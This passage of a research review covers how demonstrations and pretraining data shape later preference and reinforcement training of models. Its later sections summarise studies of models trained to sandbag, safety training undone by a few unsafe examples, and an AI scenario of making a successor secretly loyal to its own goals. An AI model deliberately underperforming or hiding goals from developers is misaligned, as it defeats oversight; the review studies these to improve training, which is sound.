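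The extra demonstrations made the outcome worse, even though they all accurately recorded what the demonstrator does. A learner without demonstrations would lose more at first, but with a good algorithm its regret grows only in proportion to √T. BRIDGE's regret grows in proportion to T, so it would eventually exceed that of the learner without demonstrations, and the demonstrations would have caused negative transfer.

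A developer who suspects that the demonstrator is flawed can widen the ball. If the demonstrator is at most 0.2 from the best policy, adding 0.2 to the radius guarantees that the wider ball contains the best policy whenever the original ball contains the demonstrator. But this requires knowing the 0.2 limit, and the radius can then never fall below 0.2, however many demonstrations there are.

Macuglia and colleagues did not test a biased demonstrator. Their demonstrations came from exactly computed optimal policies in the two small tasks and from well-trained agents in the other two. They also replaced actions at random, but this imitates a careless expert rather than one with a consistent bad habit. The closest evidence on bias is the Reacher experiment with a very small radius, where good policies fell outside the ball and regret stayed high.

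Besides widening the ball around the cloned policy, a developer could change how that policy is trained. However, *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to making a pretrained policy a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

### A demonstrator who is only partly good

An earlier theoretical result in *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) seems to suggest the opposite, but it is narrower than Macuglia and colleagues describe. They cite the paper as having shown that pretraining on data from a non-expert gives no statistical improvement when the learner receives rewards.

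In Xie and colleagues' setting, the learner has a reference policy and sees the true reward at every step. It can run the reference policy or any other, and it has to find a policy within ε of the best in as few attempts as possible. The quality of the reference policy is its coverage ratio, C, the same measure that Chi and colleagues apply to datasets, where 1 is the best possible value. With H steps, S situations and A actions, two simple strategies need roughly these numbers of attempts:

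- running only the reference policy and learning from the recordings: H³ × S × C/ε²
- ignoring the reference policy and exploring from scratch: H³ × S × A/ε²

Xie and colleagues proved that when C is at least 2, no method can beat the better of these strategies in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors, so combining the reference policy with clever exploration gains nothing more. The reference policy itself can still help a great deal. With 10 actions, the learner needs about 30% as many attempts as the scratch baseline when C is 3, but it may as well ignore the reference policy when C is 20.

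The proof uses a task made of many separate bandit problems. In each one, the reference policy chooses at random among a few actions, one of which is the best. The learner can tell from these choices which actions to consider but not which is best, so it still has to try them all.

BRIDGE's expert always chooses a best action. If there is only one best policy, the expert's demonstrations have a coverage ratio of 1, where the lower bound doesn't apply. An optimal demonstrator would also help a learner that receives rewards, since cloning alone approaches the best policy as demonstrations accumulate. Xie and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm learns faster when the ratio is very close to 1. Most of the contrast between the two papers therefore comes from the quality of the demonstrator, so it doesn't show that prior data is worth more when people give comparisons instead of rewards.

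Xie and colleagues count every run of the reference policy towards the learner's total number of runs, whereas BRIDGE's regret bound adds nothing for collecting demonstrations. Comparing the two results therefore favours BRIDGE if an expert has to record the demonstrations specially.

### Gains from incomplete data

The lower bound also assumes that the reference policy does everything the best policy does, at least occasionally. Xie and colleagues found that mixing stored behaviour with exploration can help when this assumption is false. In their example, the reference policy covers the best behaviour only up to some step. The learner follows it to that step, explores from there, and then uses more runs of the reference policy to learn the early steps.

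The number of attempts this needs is at most about

S × [H² × h × C + (H − h)³ × A × C²]/ε²

where h is the last step that the reference policy covers and C is its coverage ratio up to that step. Take a task with 20 steps, 10 actions and a C of 2. If the reference policy is good for 18 steps, the formula gives 18% of the attempts needed from scratch. If it is good for 10 steps, the figure is 60%. If it is good for only 5, the figure is 174%, and the learner should start from scratch. These are upper bounds without constants, so they show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

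In practice, the gaps in a dataset rarely all come after one step. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) allows them to fall anywhere. Because one missing action is enough to make the ordinary coverage ratio infinite, the paper sets aside a fraction σ of what the best policy does and measures coverage on the rest. Its learner estimates what the stored data contains, collects some new attempts that resemble that data and others that fill its gaps, then learns from all of the old and new data.

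In favourable cases, the new exploration needed grows only in proportion to σ, the share of the best policy's behaviour missing from the stored data. If that share is a tenth, the learner may need only about a tenth of the exploration required to learn from scratch. This method can beat both learning from stored data alone and learning from scratch. The lower bound rules out beating both when coverage is complete, because learning from the stored data is then already so efficient that exploration can add little.

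### Stored data without a hard limit

Neither of these methods confines the learner to policies that resemble the stored behaviour. *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (Tan and Xu, 2024) shows that a much simpler method can also be safe. It puts the stored data into the replay buffer of an algorithm that explores optimistically, which means favouring actions that could still be very good given everything the algorithm has seen.

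Their regret bound splits the task into a part that the stored data covers well and a part that the learner must explore. The learner doesn't need to know the best split, because the bound holds for all of them. One possible split treats the whole task as unexplored, so even with very poor data the bound grows in proportion to the square root of the number of new attempts, as it would without stored data. The bound is lower where coverage is good.

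In the cup example, recordings of an arm throwing cups away would show such a learner what happens when the arm throws a cup away, but not that standing the cup up is a bad idea. The recordings contain no attempts to stand a cup up, so an optimistic learner would have a reason to try it.

BRIDGE uses the same recordings both to estimate the environment's dynamics, which requires only accurate recordings, and to determine which policies could be best, which requires an optimal demonstrator. The second use lets it learn from a handful of demonstrations without rewards, but also causes the permanent error.

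For Tan and Xu's guarantee to hold, the stored data can record bad behaviour, but its rewards must come from the same task that the learner now faces. If an old sensor had recorded every discarded cup as a success, the learner would start with false evidence that throwing cups away earns reward, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

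## Language models trained on unreliable demonstrations before comparisons

BRIDGE's guarantee requires an optimal demonstrator. Developers of language models rarely have one, because they increasingly train models on tasks that annotators find hard, such as writing a long program without bugs. The same annotators must also judge the model's answers. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) examines whether the feedback stage still improves a model when both the demonstrations and the comparisons come from supervisors who make mistakes.

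### Small models and hurried people as supervisors

Studying this question requires tasks that the supervisors often get wrong but for which the researchers know the correct answers. In most of the experiments, a small language model supervised a larger one. The researchers split each training set in half and trained the small model on the correct answers to the first half. The small model then answered the second half, and its answers became the larger model's demonstrations.

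A second copy of the small model acted as the judge. It learned from pairs of answers, one correct and the other from a half-trained version of the small model. Its mistakes therefore came from its limited ability to assess answers rather than from randomly flipped judgments.

| Task | Examples before splitting | Supervisor's parameters | Learner's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 8,500 | 2 billion | 7 billion |
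| GSM8K | 8,500 | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| BIRD (database queries) | 8,500 | 2 billion | 70 billion |
| SaferPaca (instructions, some of them unsafe) | 10,000 | 2 billion | 7 billion |

Ye and colleagues also recruited online workers to supervise the 70-billion-parameter model. The workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, without searching and with one to two minutes for each. In each of two later rounds, workers compared 1,000 pairs of answers, spending about 30 seconds on each pair.

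### Why DPO stalled

In all four simulated settings, the larger model became more accurate than the small model whose flawed demonstrations it was fine-tuned on. It still did much worse than the same model fine-tuned on correct answers, because it had learned some of the small model's mistakes.

DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse, even though the comparisons were expected to correct those mistakes. A filter had kept only the 15% of comparisons in which the judge was most confident. After one round, the 7-billion-parameter learner reached 36% accuracy on GSM8K with the filter and 32% without it.

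DPO improved the model on GSM8K when a perfect judge made the comparisons, even after fine-tuning on flawed demonstrations. It failed when both the demonstrations and the comparisons were flawed.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Suppose flawed demonstrations have taught a model to use the wrong method 90% of the time and the right one 10%. The comparisons then give one of the methods a reward advantage of one point. By the closed-form solution that DPO is built on, the right method ends up with these shares:

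| β | Comparisons favour the right method | Comparisons favour the wrong method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.0005% |
| 1 | 23% | 4% |

If the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model is weak, good comparisons can correct the model's errors, but bad ones can eliminate the right method. A strong penalty limits that damage but leaves the model wrong most of the time, whatever the judge's labels. The experiments followed this pattern. Smaller values of the penalty weight β consistently did better with a perfect judge, but only a fairly large β gave any gain with the small judge, and that kept the model close to the fine-tuned version that needed correcting.

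After four rounds, three variants of DPO with loss functions designed for noisy preferences scored between 33.9% and 35.3% on GSM8K, about the same as ordinary DPO at 34.1%. Ye and colleagues suggest that such methods are better suited to random errors than to the systematic errors in their data.

### Repairing the demonstrations

Their alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses the comparisons to repair the prior data instead of adjusting the model. Each round has five steps:

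1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the other half, so that it can't simply repeat a demonstration it has memorised.
3. Where the new answer differs enough from the stored one (in GSM8K, where the final number is different), ask the judge which is better.
4. Replace the stored answer if the judge prefers the new one. At most 15% of the dataset changes in a round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
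5. Fine-tune a fresh model on the repaired dataset.

Because of the last step, no model starts from the previous model's weights, so an error persists only if it stays in the data. Training for π\*0.6 also restarted from the original pretrained model after each round of robot practice, for a similar reason.

ILR improved the fine-tuned model more than DPO did in all four simulated settings, and it beat DPO in the human study too. These are the accuracies on GSM8K with the 2-billion-parameter supervisor:

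| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on pairs of new answers and demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The gap after one round is too small to mean much, but it later widens to almost four points. More feedback does not explain ILR's advantage, since ILR needed at most one comparison per question in each round, while DPO drew its filtered set from three. In the middle row, DPO trained on the kind of pairs that ILR compares and its performance still declined, so the advantage seems to come from how ILR uses the judgements rather than from which answers the judge compares.

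### When repair lowers the error rate

For example, an invented dataset has 1,000 demonstrations, of which 400 are wrong. A model trained on them is also right 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the demonstrations. When only one of the two answers, the demonstration's or the model's, is right, the judge picks it 70% of the time. Any number of demonstrations can be replaced.

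For the 400 wrong demonstrations, the model offers a correct answer 240 times, and the judge accepts 168 of these. For the 600 correct ones, the model offers a wrong answer 240 times, and the judge mistakenly accepts 72. The number of wrong demonstrations falls by 96, to 304. If each new model is as accurate as its data, the later rounds go as follows:

| Judge's accuracy | Wrong at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
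|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 400 | 304 | 219 | 151 |
| 50% | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 40% | 400 | 448 | 497 | 547 |

The threshold is 50% only because the model and the demonstrations are equally accurate. If the demonstrations are right with probability a, the model with probability m, and the judge with probability c when exactly one answer is right, the error rate falls when

c/(1 − c) > [a/(1 − a)] / [m/(1 − m)]

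The comparisons don't have to be more accurate than the demonstrations. If the model is right 70% of the time and the demonstrations 60%, even a judge who is right 40% of the time will improve the data slightly. But good demonstrations are easier to make worse. If they are 90% correct and the model is 70% correct, the judge has to be right more than 79% of the time to improve them. In a set of 1,000, the 70% judge from the first example would repair 49 demonstrations and damage 81, raising the number of errors from 100 to 132. ILR is therefore suited to bad data, and a developer who overestimates how bad the data is could make it worse by using ILR.

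Real errors are also not independent. If all the demonstrations share a misconception, the models trained on both halves will learn it and propose the same wrong answer already in the dataset, so the judge will have no alternative to choose. The errors left after a few rounds are probably mostly of this kind, or ones the judge can't recognise. In GSM8K, the accuracy of the repaired data levelled off at about the same value for several caps.

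### Refinement without a judge

When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with model answers without asking a judge, performance fell in every task. The formula implies that such replacement should help whenever the model is more accurate than the demonstrations, and the larger models were more accurate than their supervisors, so the formula is incomplete. One reason for the drop may be that the replacements came from models trained on only half the data. Ye and colleagues suggest another, model collapse, in which models deteriorate when they train on their own unselected output.

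*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) found a similar limit in classification. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini repeatedly revised labels using only their own judgement, accuracy rose slightly on one of three hard tasks and fell on the other two, which involved patents and protein structures. The paper attributes this to gaps in the models' knowledge.

Theory supports the same conclusion. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses a strong model that rewrites a weak supervisor's answers after reading a few examples of them. The analysis assumes that the strong model already has the necessary skills and only has to infer which one the supervisor wants. Suppose the supervisor wants short answers, but the examples are flawed enough that 10% of the time the model infers it should write long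 ones. About 10% of the rewritten answers will then be long, however many the model rewrites.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that both this kind of refinement and direct training on the weak answers leave an error that more data can't remove. They also describe a procedure that would remove the error, but consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The proof does not cover ILR, whose judge adds information after the model makes its proposal.

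### How far the comparison with DPO goes

Ye and colleagues chose DPO because it is stable and needs little compute. Their results don't show that every method of learning from comparisons would fail, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a 2026 conference paper, reports more success with weak judges. Its method gives more weight to comparisons in which a weak model is confident, and with 20% of the human annotations it outperformed standard DPO with all of them. Confidence also helped in Ye and colleagues' experiments, but not enough. The results may differ partly because the 2026 paper concerns unreliable comparisons, whereas Ye and colleagues' learner had also been trained to imitate unreliable demonstrations.

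The researchers also had a trustworthy way to measure performance, which a developer in this situation would lack. In the human study, they used it to compare several settings for both methods and keep those that performed best in the first round. A developer would also need such a measure to know when to stop, because ILR's accuracy on GSM8K peaked in the third round.

The hurried workers resemble real annotators more than small models do, but their mistakes came partly from a lack of time. Someone who can't follow a proof after a week of study may make different mistakes from someone who has 30 seconds to compare two recipes.

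Even the "correct" answers in one task, BIRD, were unreliable. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 BIRD training examples by hand and had to correct 372 (62%). The small supervisor in the BIRD experiment had therefore learned from many flawed queries, and the model fine-tuned on "ground truth" had also copied some of the flaws.

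### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

Zhu and Kang studied a feedback stage in which a program rewards each of the model's answers that matches a stored answer key. Earlier work had reported that models learn almost as well when every answer in the key is wrong. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the dataset from that work were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to match the same answer in a different format.

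When a 7-billion-parameter maths model was trained with only wrong answers in the answer key, its accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with a clean key, and no better than when it was rewarded only for the format of its answers. The wrong answers came from the same base model, so training rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. Random numbers in the key lowered accuracy further, to below its level before training.

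Human errors were similarly harmful. Across five base models, training on the original 600 BIRD examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a threshold for this kind of training that resembles the one for ILR. They define

J = share of right answers rewarded − share of wrong answers rewarded

J is the share of right answers a checker rewards minus the share of wrong answers it rewards. If a checker rewards 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5 and training improves the model. If it rewards 40% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, J is −0.1 and training makes the model worse. In the mathematical model, as long as J is above zero, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy. In experiments on Python programming with artificial errors, training switched from helping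 to harming when J fell below zero, as predicted.

Zhu and Kang's results seem to contradict the claim about final accuracy. With half the answer key wrong, accuracy on one maths test stayed about 3% below the clean result, and they saw no further gains from longer training. The results probably differ because of where the errors fall. A checker that errs at random will reward the right answer to a given question more often than a wrong one. But if the key for that question is wrong, the checker always rejects the right answer and rewards the wrong one that matches the key. J is then negative for that question, even if it is positive on average.

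In the same model, when a question has several correct methods, training eventually concentrates on the one that was most likely at the start. The demonstrations can therefore determine which method the language model ends up using.

### Whether to fine-tune on weak demonstrations at all

Ye and colleagues' main comparisons start from fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether a developer with poor demonstrations should skip fine-tuning on them. Other studies have tested feedback without that stage. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning alone hardly converged because the base model followed the task so poorly that nearly all its answers scored low. In one run, the reward rose while the success rate stayed flat.

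*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given noisy rewards or very few problems. The model learned substantially only after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning rather than on final answers alone. It did best when the researchers had first continued its pretraining on relevant text.

Demonstrations from a weak supervisor can also prepare a model to learn from weak feedback. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, another 2026 conference paper, studied models that researchers had trained to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit the weak supervisor's mistakes. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's demonstrations first got them to stop underperforming on purpose, and reinforcement learning could then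 bring out their full ability. When the supervisor was only moderately weaker than the model, fine-tuning alone was nearly enough. These methods worked only if the model could not distinguish training from real use.

This result is more hopeful than Ye and colleagues', but the problem was also easier, since the models already had the skill and did not show it. A flawed demonstration may be enough to show a model what kind of answer to attempt. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning.

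In other cases, the first stage does harm. *RECIPE* (2026) trained models to plan the steps of practical tasks, using either human annotations or weak labels that a program derived from instructional videos. On an unfamiliar test set, the model scored 23.1 before this training. Fine-tuning on weak labels alone lowered the score to 13.7, and fine-tuning on a mixture with 25% human annotations lowered it to 12.8. For two of the three model sizes, reinforcement learning on weak labels alone did about as well as reinforcement learning on human annotations, or better, and for the third it did slightly worse. Fine-tuning also did badly with human annotations alone and did best with a mixture, so noise in the labels was not its only problem.

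The 2026 survey reports that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the base model is weak and can harm a strong one. It also cites evidence that early fine-tuning checkpoints are better starting points for reinforcement learning than late ones. This is consistent with the card-game result, where reinforcement learning could not make up for overly long supervised training.

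## Language models pretrained on unfiltered text before feedback

Demonstrations are only a small part of a language model's prior data. During pretraining, which comes before fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. This text includes insults, private phone numbers and badly formatted code, and a model that predicts such text well can also write it. Developers usually let the model learn all of this, then use feedback to suppress what they don't want.

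Feedback alone can't turn random weights into a model that writes sentences, so studies of pretraining can't use a model trained only on feedback as a baseline. They instead vary which text the model is trained on, how much of it, and when.

### Scoring the text during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether using preferences from the start works better than teaching a model bad behaviour and then removing it. They trained models with 124 million parameters, which was small for the time, on 3.32 billion tokens each. A program, rather than human judges, scored every sentence or line of the training text. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide.

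The most successful method overall was conditional training. It puts a marker meaning "good" before each sentence or line that scores above a threshold, and a marker meaning "bad" before the rest. The model learns to predict the markers along with the text. When using the model, the developer supplies the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed it in training.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 training sentences are toxic, and the scoring program marks 18 of them "bad" and every other sentence "good". A model that imitates all the text will write toxic sentences 2% of the time. After the "good" marker, it imitates only the other 982 sentences, two of which are toxic, so the rate falls to 0.2%. The model has still learned vocabulary, grammar and facts from the 18 bad sentences. π\*0.6 labels robot actions in much the same way and also keeps the bad examples.

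Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using the scores with ordinary pretraining.

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | marks it as bad | best overall balance of good behaviour and ability |
| Filtering | removes low-scoring documents and repeats the others | much less bad text, but a loss of ability in two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | lowers the probability of its tokens | large gain on toxicity, small gains elsewhere |
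| Reward-weighted regression | gives it less weight | slight gain, with a loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | gives it less weight if it scores below expectation | slight gain, with a loss of ability |

A classifier gave text from the ordinary model an average toxicity score of 0.0141, where 1 means certainly toxic. Conditional training lowered this to 0.0011. The score was still falling when training ended, so more data would probably have lowered it further.

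Conditional training reduced general ability only slightly. The models matched ordinary pretraining on tests of language understanding but were worse at writing working programs, a task on which only filtering matched ordinary pretraining. Their text was also somewhat less varied.

The models were also less likely to produce bad text in response to adversarial prompts. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for such prompts over ten rounds. After the last round, conditional training still outperformed ordinary pretraining by up to a factor of ten on toxicity and personal information. But every model's behaviour kept getting worse over the rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

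*Introspective X Training* (2026), a later and related method, replaces the two markers with five quality labels, from low to high, or with a written critique of each document. It also uses them during supervised fine-tuning, placing the label or critique in the instructions that precede a conversation.

### Feedback only at the end

To imitate the usual order, Korbak and colleagues took models partway through ordinary pretraining and used the scores only from then on. One model used them for the last half of its training text and another for about the last tenth. These models wrote 1.8 and 2.3 detected items of personal information per 1,000 characters, respectively, compared with 1.3 for a model that used the scores throughout. Neither late model matched the model that used them throughout on any of the three tasks.

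The late models were also more vulnerable to hostile prompts. In the test on personal information, the model trained with scores throughout took ten rounds of hostile prompting to perform as badly as a late model did after one.

This comparison changes both the timing and the amount of feedback. The early model trained on scores for twice as much text as one late model and eleven times as much as the other. Korbak and colleagues link their result to the amount of feedback. Because a program does the scoring, extra feedback is easy to get, so the practical advice may still hold. But the experiment doesn't show that a given number of judgements helps more early than late.

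In another respect the test favoured the late models, because it spent 10% or 50% of the training budget on fine-tuning, while developers normally spend less than 2%. All the late models in the comparison learned by supervised methods. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the standard method for human feedback, but left it out because they could not get competitive results.

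### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) gave early evidence that filtering bad text out of pretraining data can have drawbacks. Models pretrained without toxic documents wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising toxicity. Removing low-quality documents also worsened recognition and, unexpectedly, made models write more toxic text.

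Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further by deliberately adding toxic text. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of clean text constant while raising 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in five-point increments, and trained two models at each level.

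Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. At each point in the text, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A network has to represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so some directions overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as its direction's largest overlap with any other concept's direction, measured by the absolute cosine of the angle between them.

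If the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for medical language, moving the network's state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from medical language, and the model gets worse at discussing medicine. At a cosine of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large.

In a toy network with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, rare concepts were the most entangled, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. Results from the large models indirectly supported this finding. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the network's internal state. After pretraining with 25% forum text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more parts of the network contained a very clear signal.

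The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic with methods such as steering, which shifts a model's internal state away from toxicity while it writes. The table compares models pretrained on clean data with models pretrained with 10% forum text. It shows toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and the last column gives the error in predicting ordinary web text.

| Pretraining | Later treatment | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
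|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% forum | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% forum | weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum | medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% forum | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained on forum text was clearly worse than the clean model before any treatment, but usually better afterward. With DPO, its score on the second set of prompts (lower is better) was less than half the clean model's. A developer who tested only the pretrained models would have chosen the clean one.

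But the advantage is less general than the paper suggests. When steering leaves the two models with similar prediction error, as with strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the model trained with forum text, the forum text helps on only one of the two sets of prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, the forum text makes little difference, lowering the first score only from 39.3 to 37.6.

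The benefit also peaked at a fairly low proportion of forum text. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With DPO, results were best at 10% to 15% and were getting worse at 20%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment, since 10% may suit only models and datasets of this size.

They also tested whether an automated attack could make the models comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests with the forum-trained model and 46% with the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

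Both groups found a use for bad text that filtering would have discarded, so these results contradict Korbak and colleagues less directly than the two titles suggest. Korbak and colleagues labelled the bad text during pretraining, whereas the forum posts had no labels and the distinction had to come from later treatment. Li and colleagues also tested a method close to conditional training, in which a written label before each post marked it as toxic or not. It scored 19.0 and 30.1 on the two sets of prompts, somewhat worse than weak steering after training on forum text.

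### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

The amount of prior data can matter even when its content stays the same. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took saved versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned each version on assistant conversations, using the learning rate (which controls how much each update changes the network) that worked best for that version.

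Springer and colleagues found that more pretraining always gave a better model before fine-tuning, but could give a worse one afterward, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on general benchmarks such as school science questions. On these tests, it was no better than a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

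Their explanation is that a network becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights the longer it trains. They tested this on much smaller models, pretrained on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, by adding random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. At first, the gains from longer pretraining outweighed this added damage, so the noisy models still got better. Beyond some point, the added damage outweighed the gains and the noisy models got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

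A simple linear network shows why. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. When it learns a pattern of strength σ, its error falls by σ². But the pattern also gives later noise something new to disturb, which adds 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the number of dimensions and γ the size of the noise. The net change is

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. In the network with noise, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the error by 3, but learning a pattern of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The network without noise would have improved by learning this weak pattern.

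A smaller learning rate reduces the damage because it changes the weights less, but the model may then not learn the new task well. In the small models, Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best on the new task. Even at that rate, very long pretraining worsened prediction of ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, and worsened performance on the new task itself in two.

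It is unclear how much this matters for large models. Springer and colleagues didn't see the effect in seven-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the one-billion-parameter model showed the effect at about 2,500. If the effect depends on this ratio, it would appear in a seven-billion-parameter model at roughly 17 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, was pretrained on 15 trillion. But no experiment in the paper establishes that the effect depends on the ratio, and none of its fine-tuning used reinforcement learning.

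### Reversion towards the pretraining text

Prior data could also limit feedback by outlasting it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model holds on to the behaviour it learned in pretraining and returns to it easily. They call this elasticity and compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the stiff springs barely stretch and the weak ones stretch a lot. The size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

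size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for every dataset

If a model is pretrained on 2 trillion tokens and safety-trained on 200 million, the ratio is 10,000 to 1. A small amount of further training on other data would damage its fit to the safety data 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes that frequencies in each dataset follow a power law. It also treats all the data as one mixture, so the order of training doesn't affect the result.

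One of the two main experiments tested whether it is easier to return a model to an earlier stage of training than to move it to a later one. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, saving a version of each at three points. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and vice versa. Training error was lower when returning to an earlier stage in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). This evidence is indirect because the two directions used different answers as training data, and the earlier answers may have been easier to predict.

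In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples behaved better at first, but their scores dropped faster after a small number of unsafe examples, and they ended up worse than models with less safety training. The researchers found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The decline later slowed, which they take as a sign that the models were back near their pretrained behaviour.

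The drop was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining. The second comparison used versions of TinyLlama, another model of about one billion parameters, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The model size and amount of text are nearly the same as in the overtraining experiments.

Ji and colleagues argue that pretraining is the part of a model that lasts, while Springer and colleagues found that long pretraining leaves a model more likely to lose what it knew. Both can be true, because Ji and colleagues measured safety after a second round of fine-tuning in the opposite direction, while Springer and colleagues measured general knowledge after a first round. Greater sensitivity to updates could explain much of both results. If every update changes an overtrained model more, a few hundred unsafe examples will undo its safety training faster, whether or not anything pulls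 it back towards its pretraining. Fine-tuning safe models towards a third behaviour, neither safe nor typical of the pretraining text, could separate the effect of sensitivity from that of a pull towards pretraining.

Researchers still use the idea of elasticity. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), for example, applies it to individual training examples. But dataset size can't be the only factor, because recent experiments have changed models' behaviour with far less than 1% of their pretraining text.

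### Stories and articles about AI

Pretraining text includes a lot of material about AI systems, such as films and novels in which they turn on people and research papers on how they might deceive their developers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model told that it is an AI assistant behaves like the AI systems in this text. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was synthetic articles, papers and stories about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI behaved well in one set of these documents and badly in the other.

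The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for about two thirds of the questions and set the rest aside to see whether the effect would spread to new situations.

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by the same DPO on more than 250,000 preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of bad choices on the questions that had matching documents. "Near the end" means the last 9% of pretraining, and "at the very end" means an extra billion tokens after pretraining, half of them synthetic.

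| Text about AI | When the model read it | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | throughout | 45% | 35% |
| Most of it removed | | 31% | 31% |
| Good behaviour added | throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good behaviour added | near the end | 6% | 24% |
| Good behaviour added | at the very end | 1% | 15% |
| Bad behaviour added | throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour added | near the end | 67% | 45% |
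| Bad behaviour added | at the very end | 74% | 46% |

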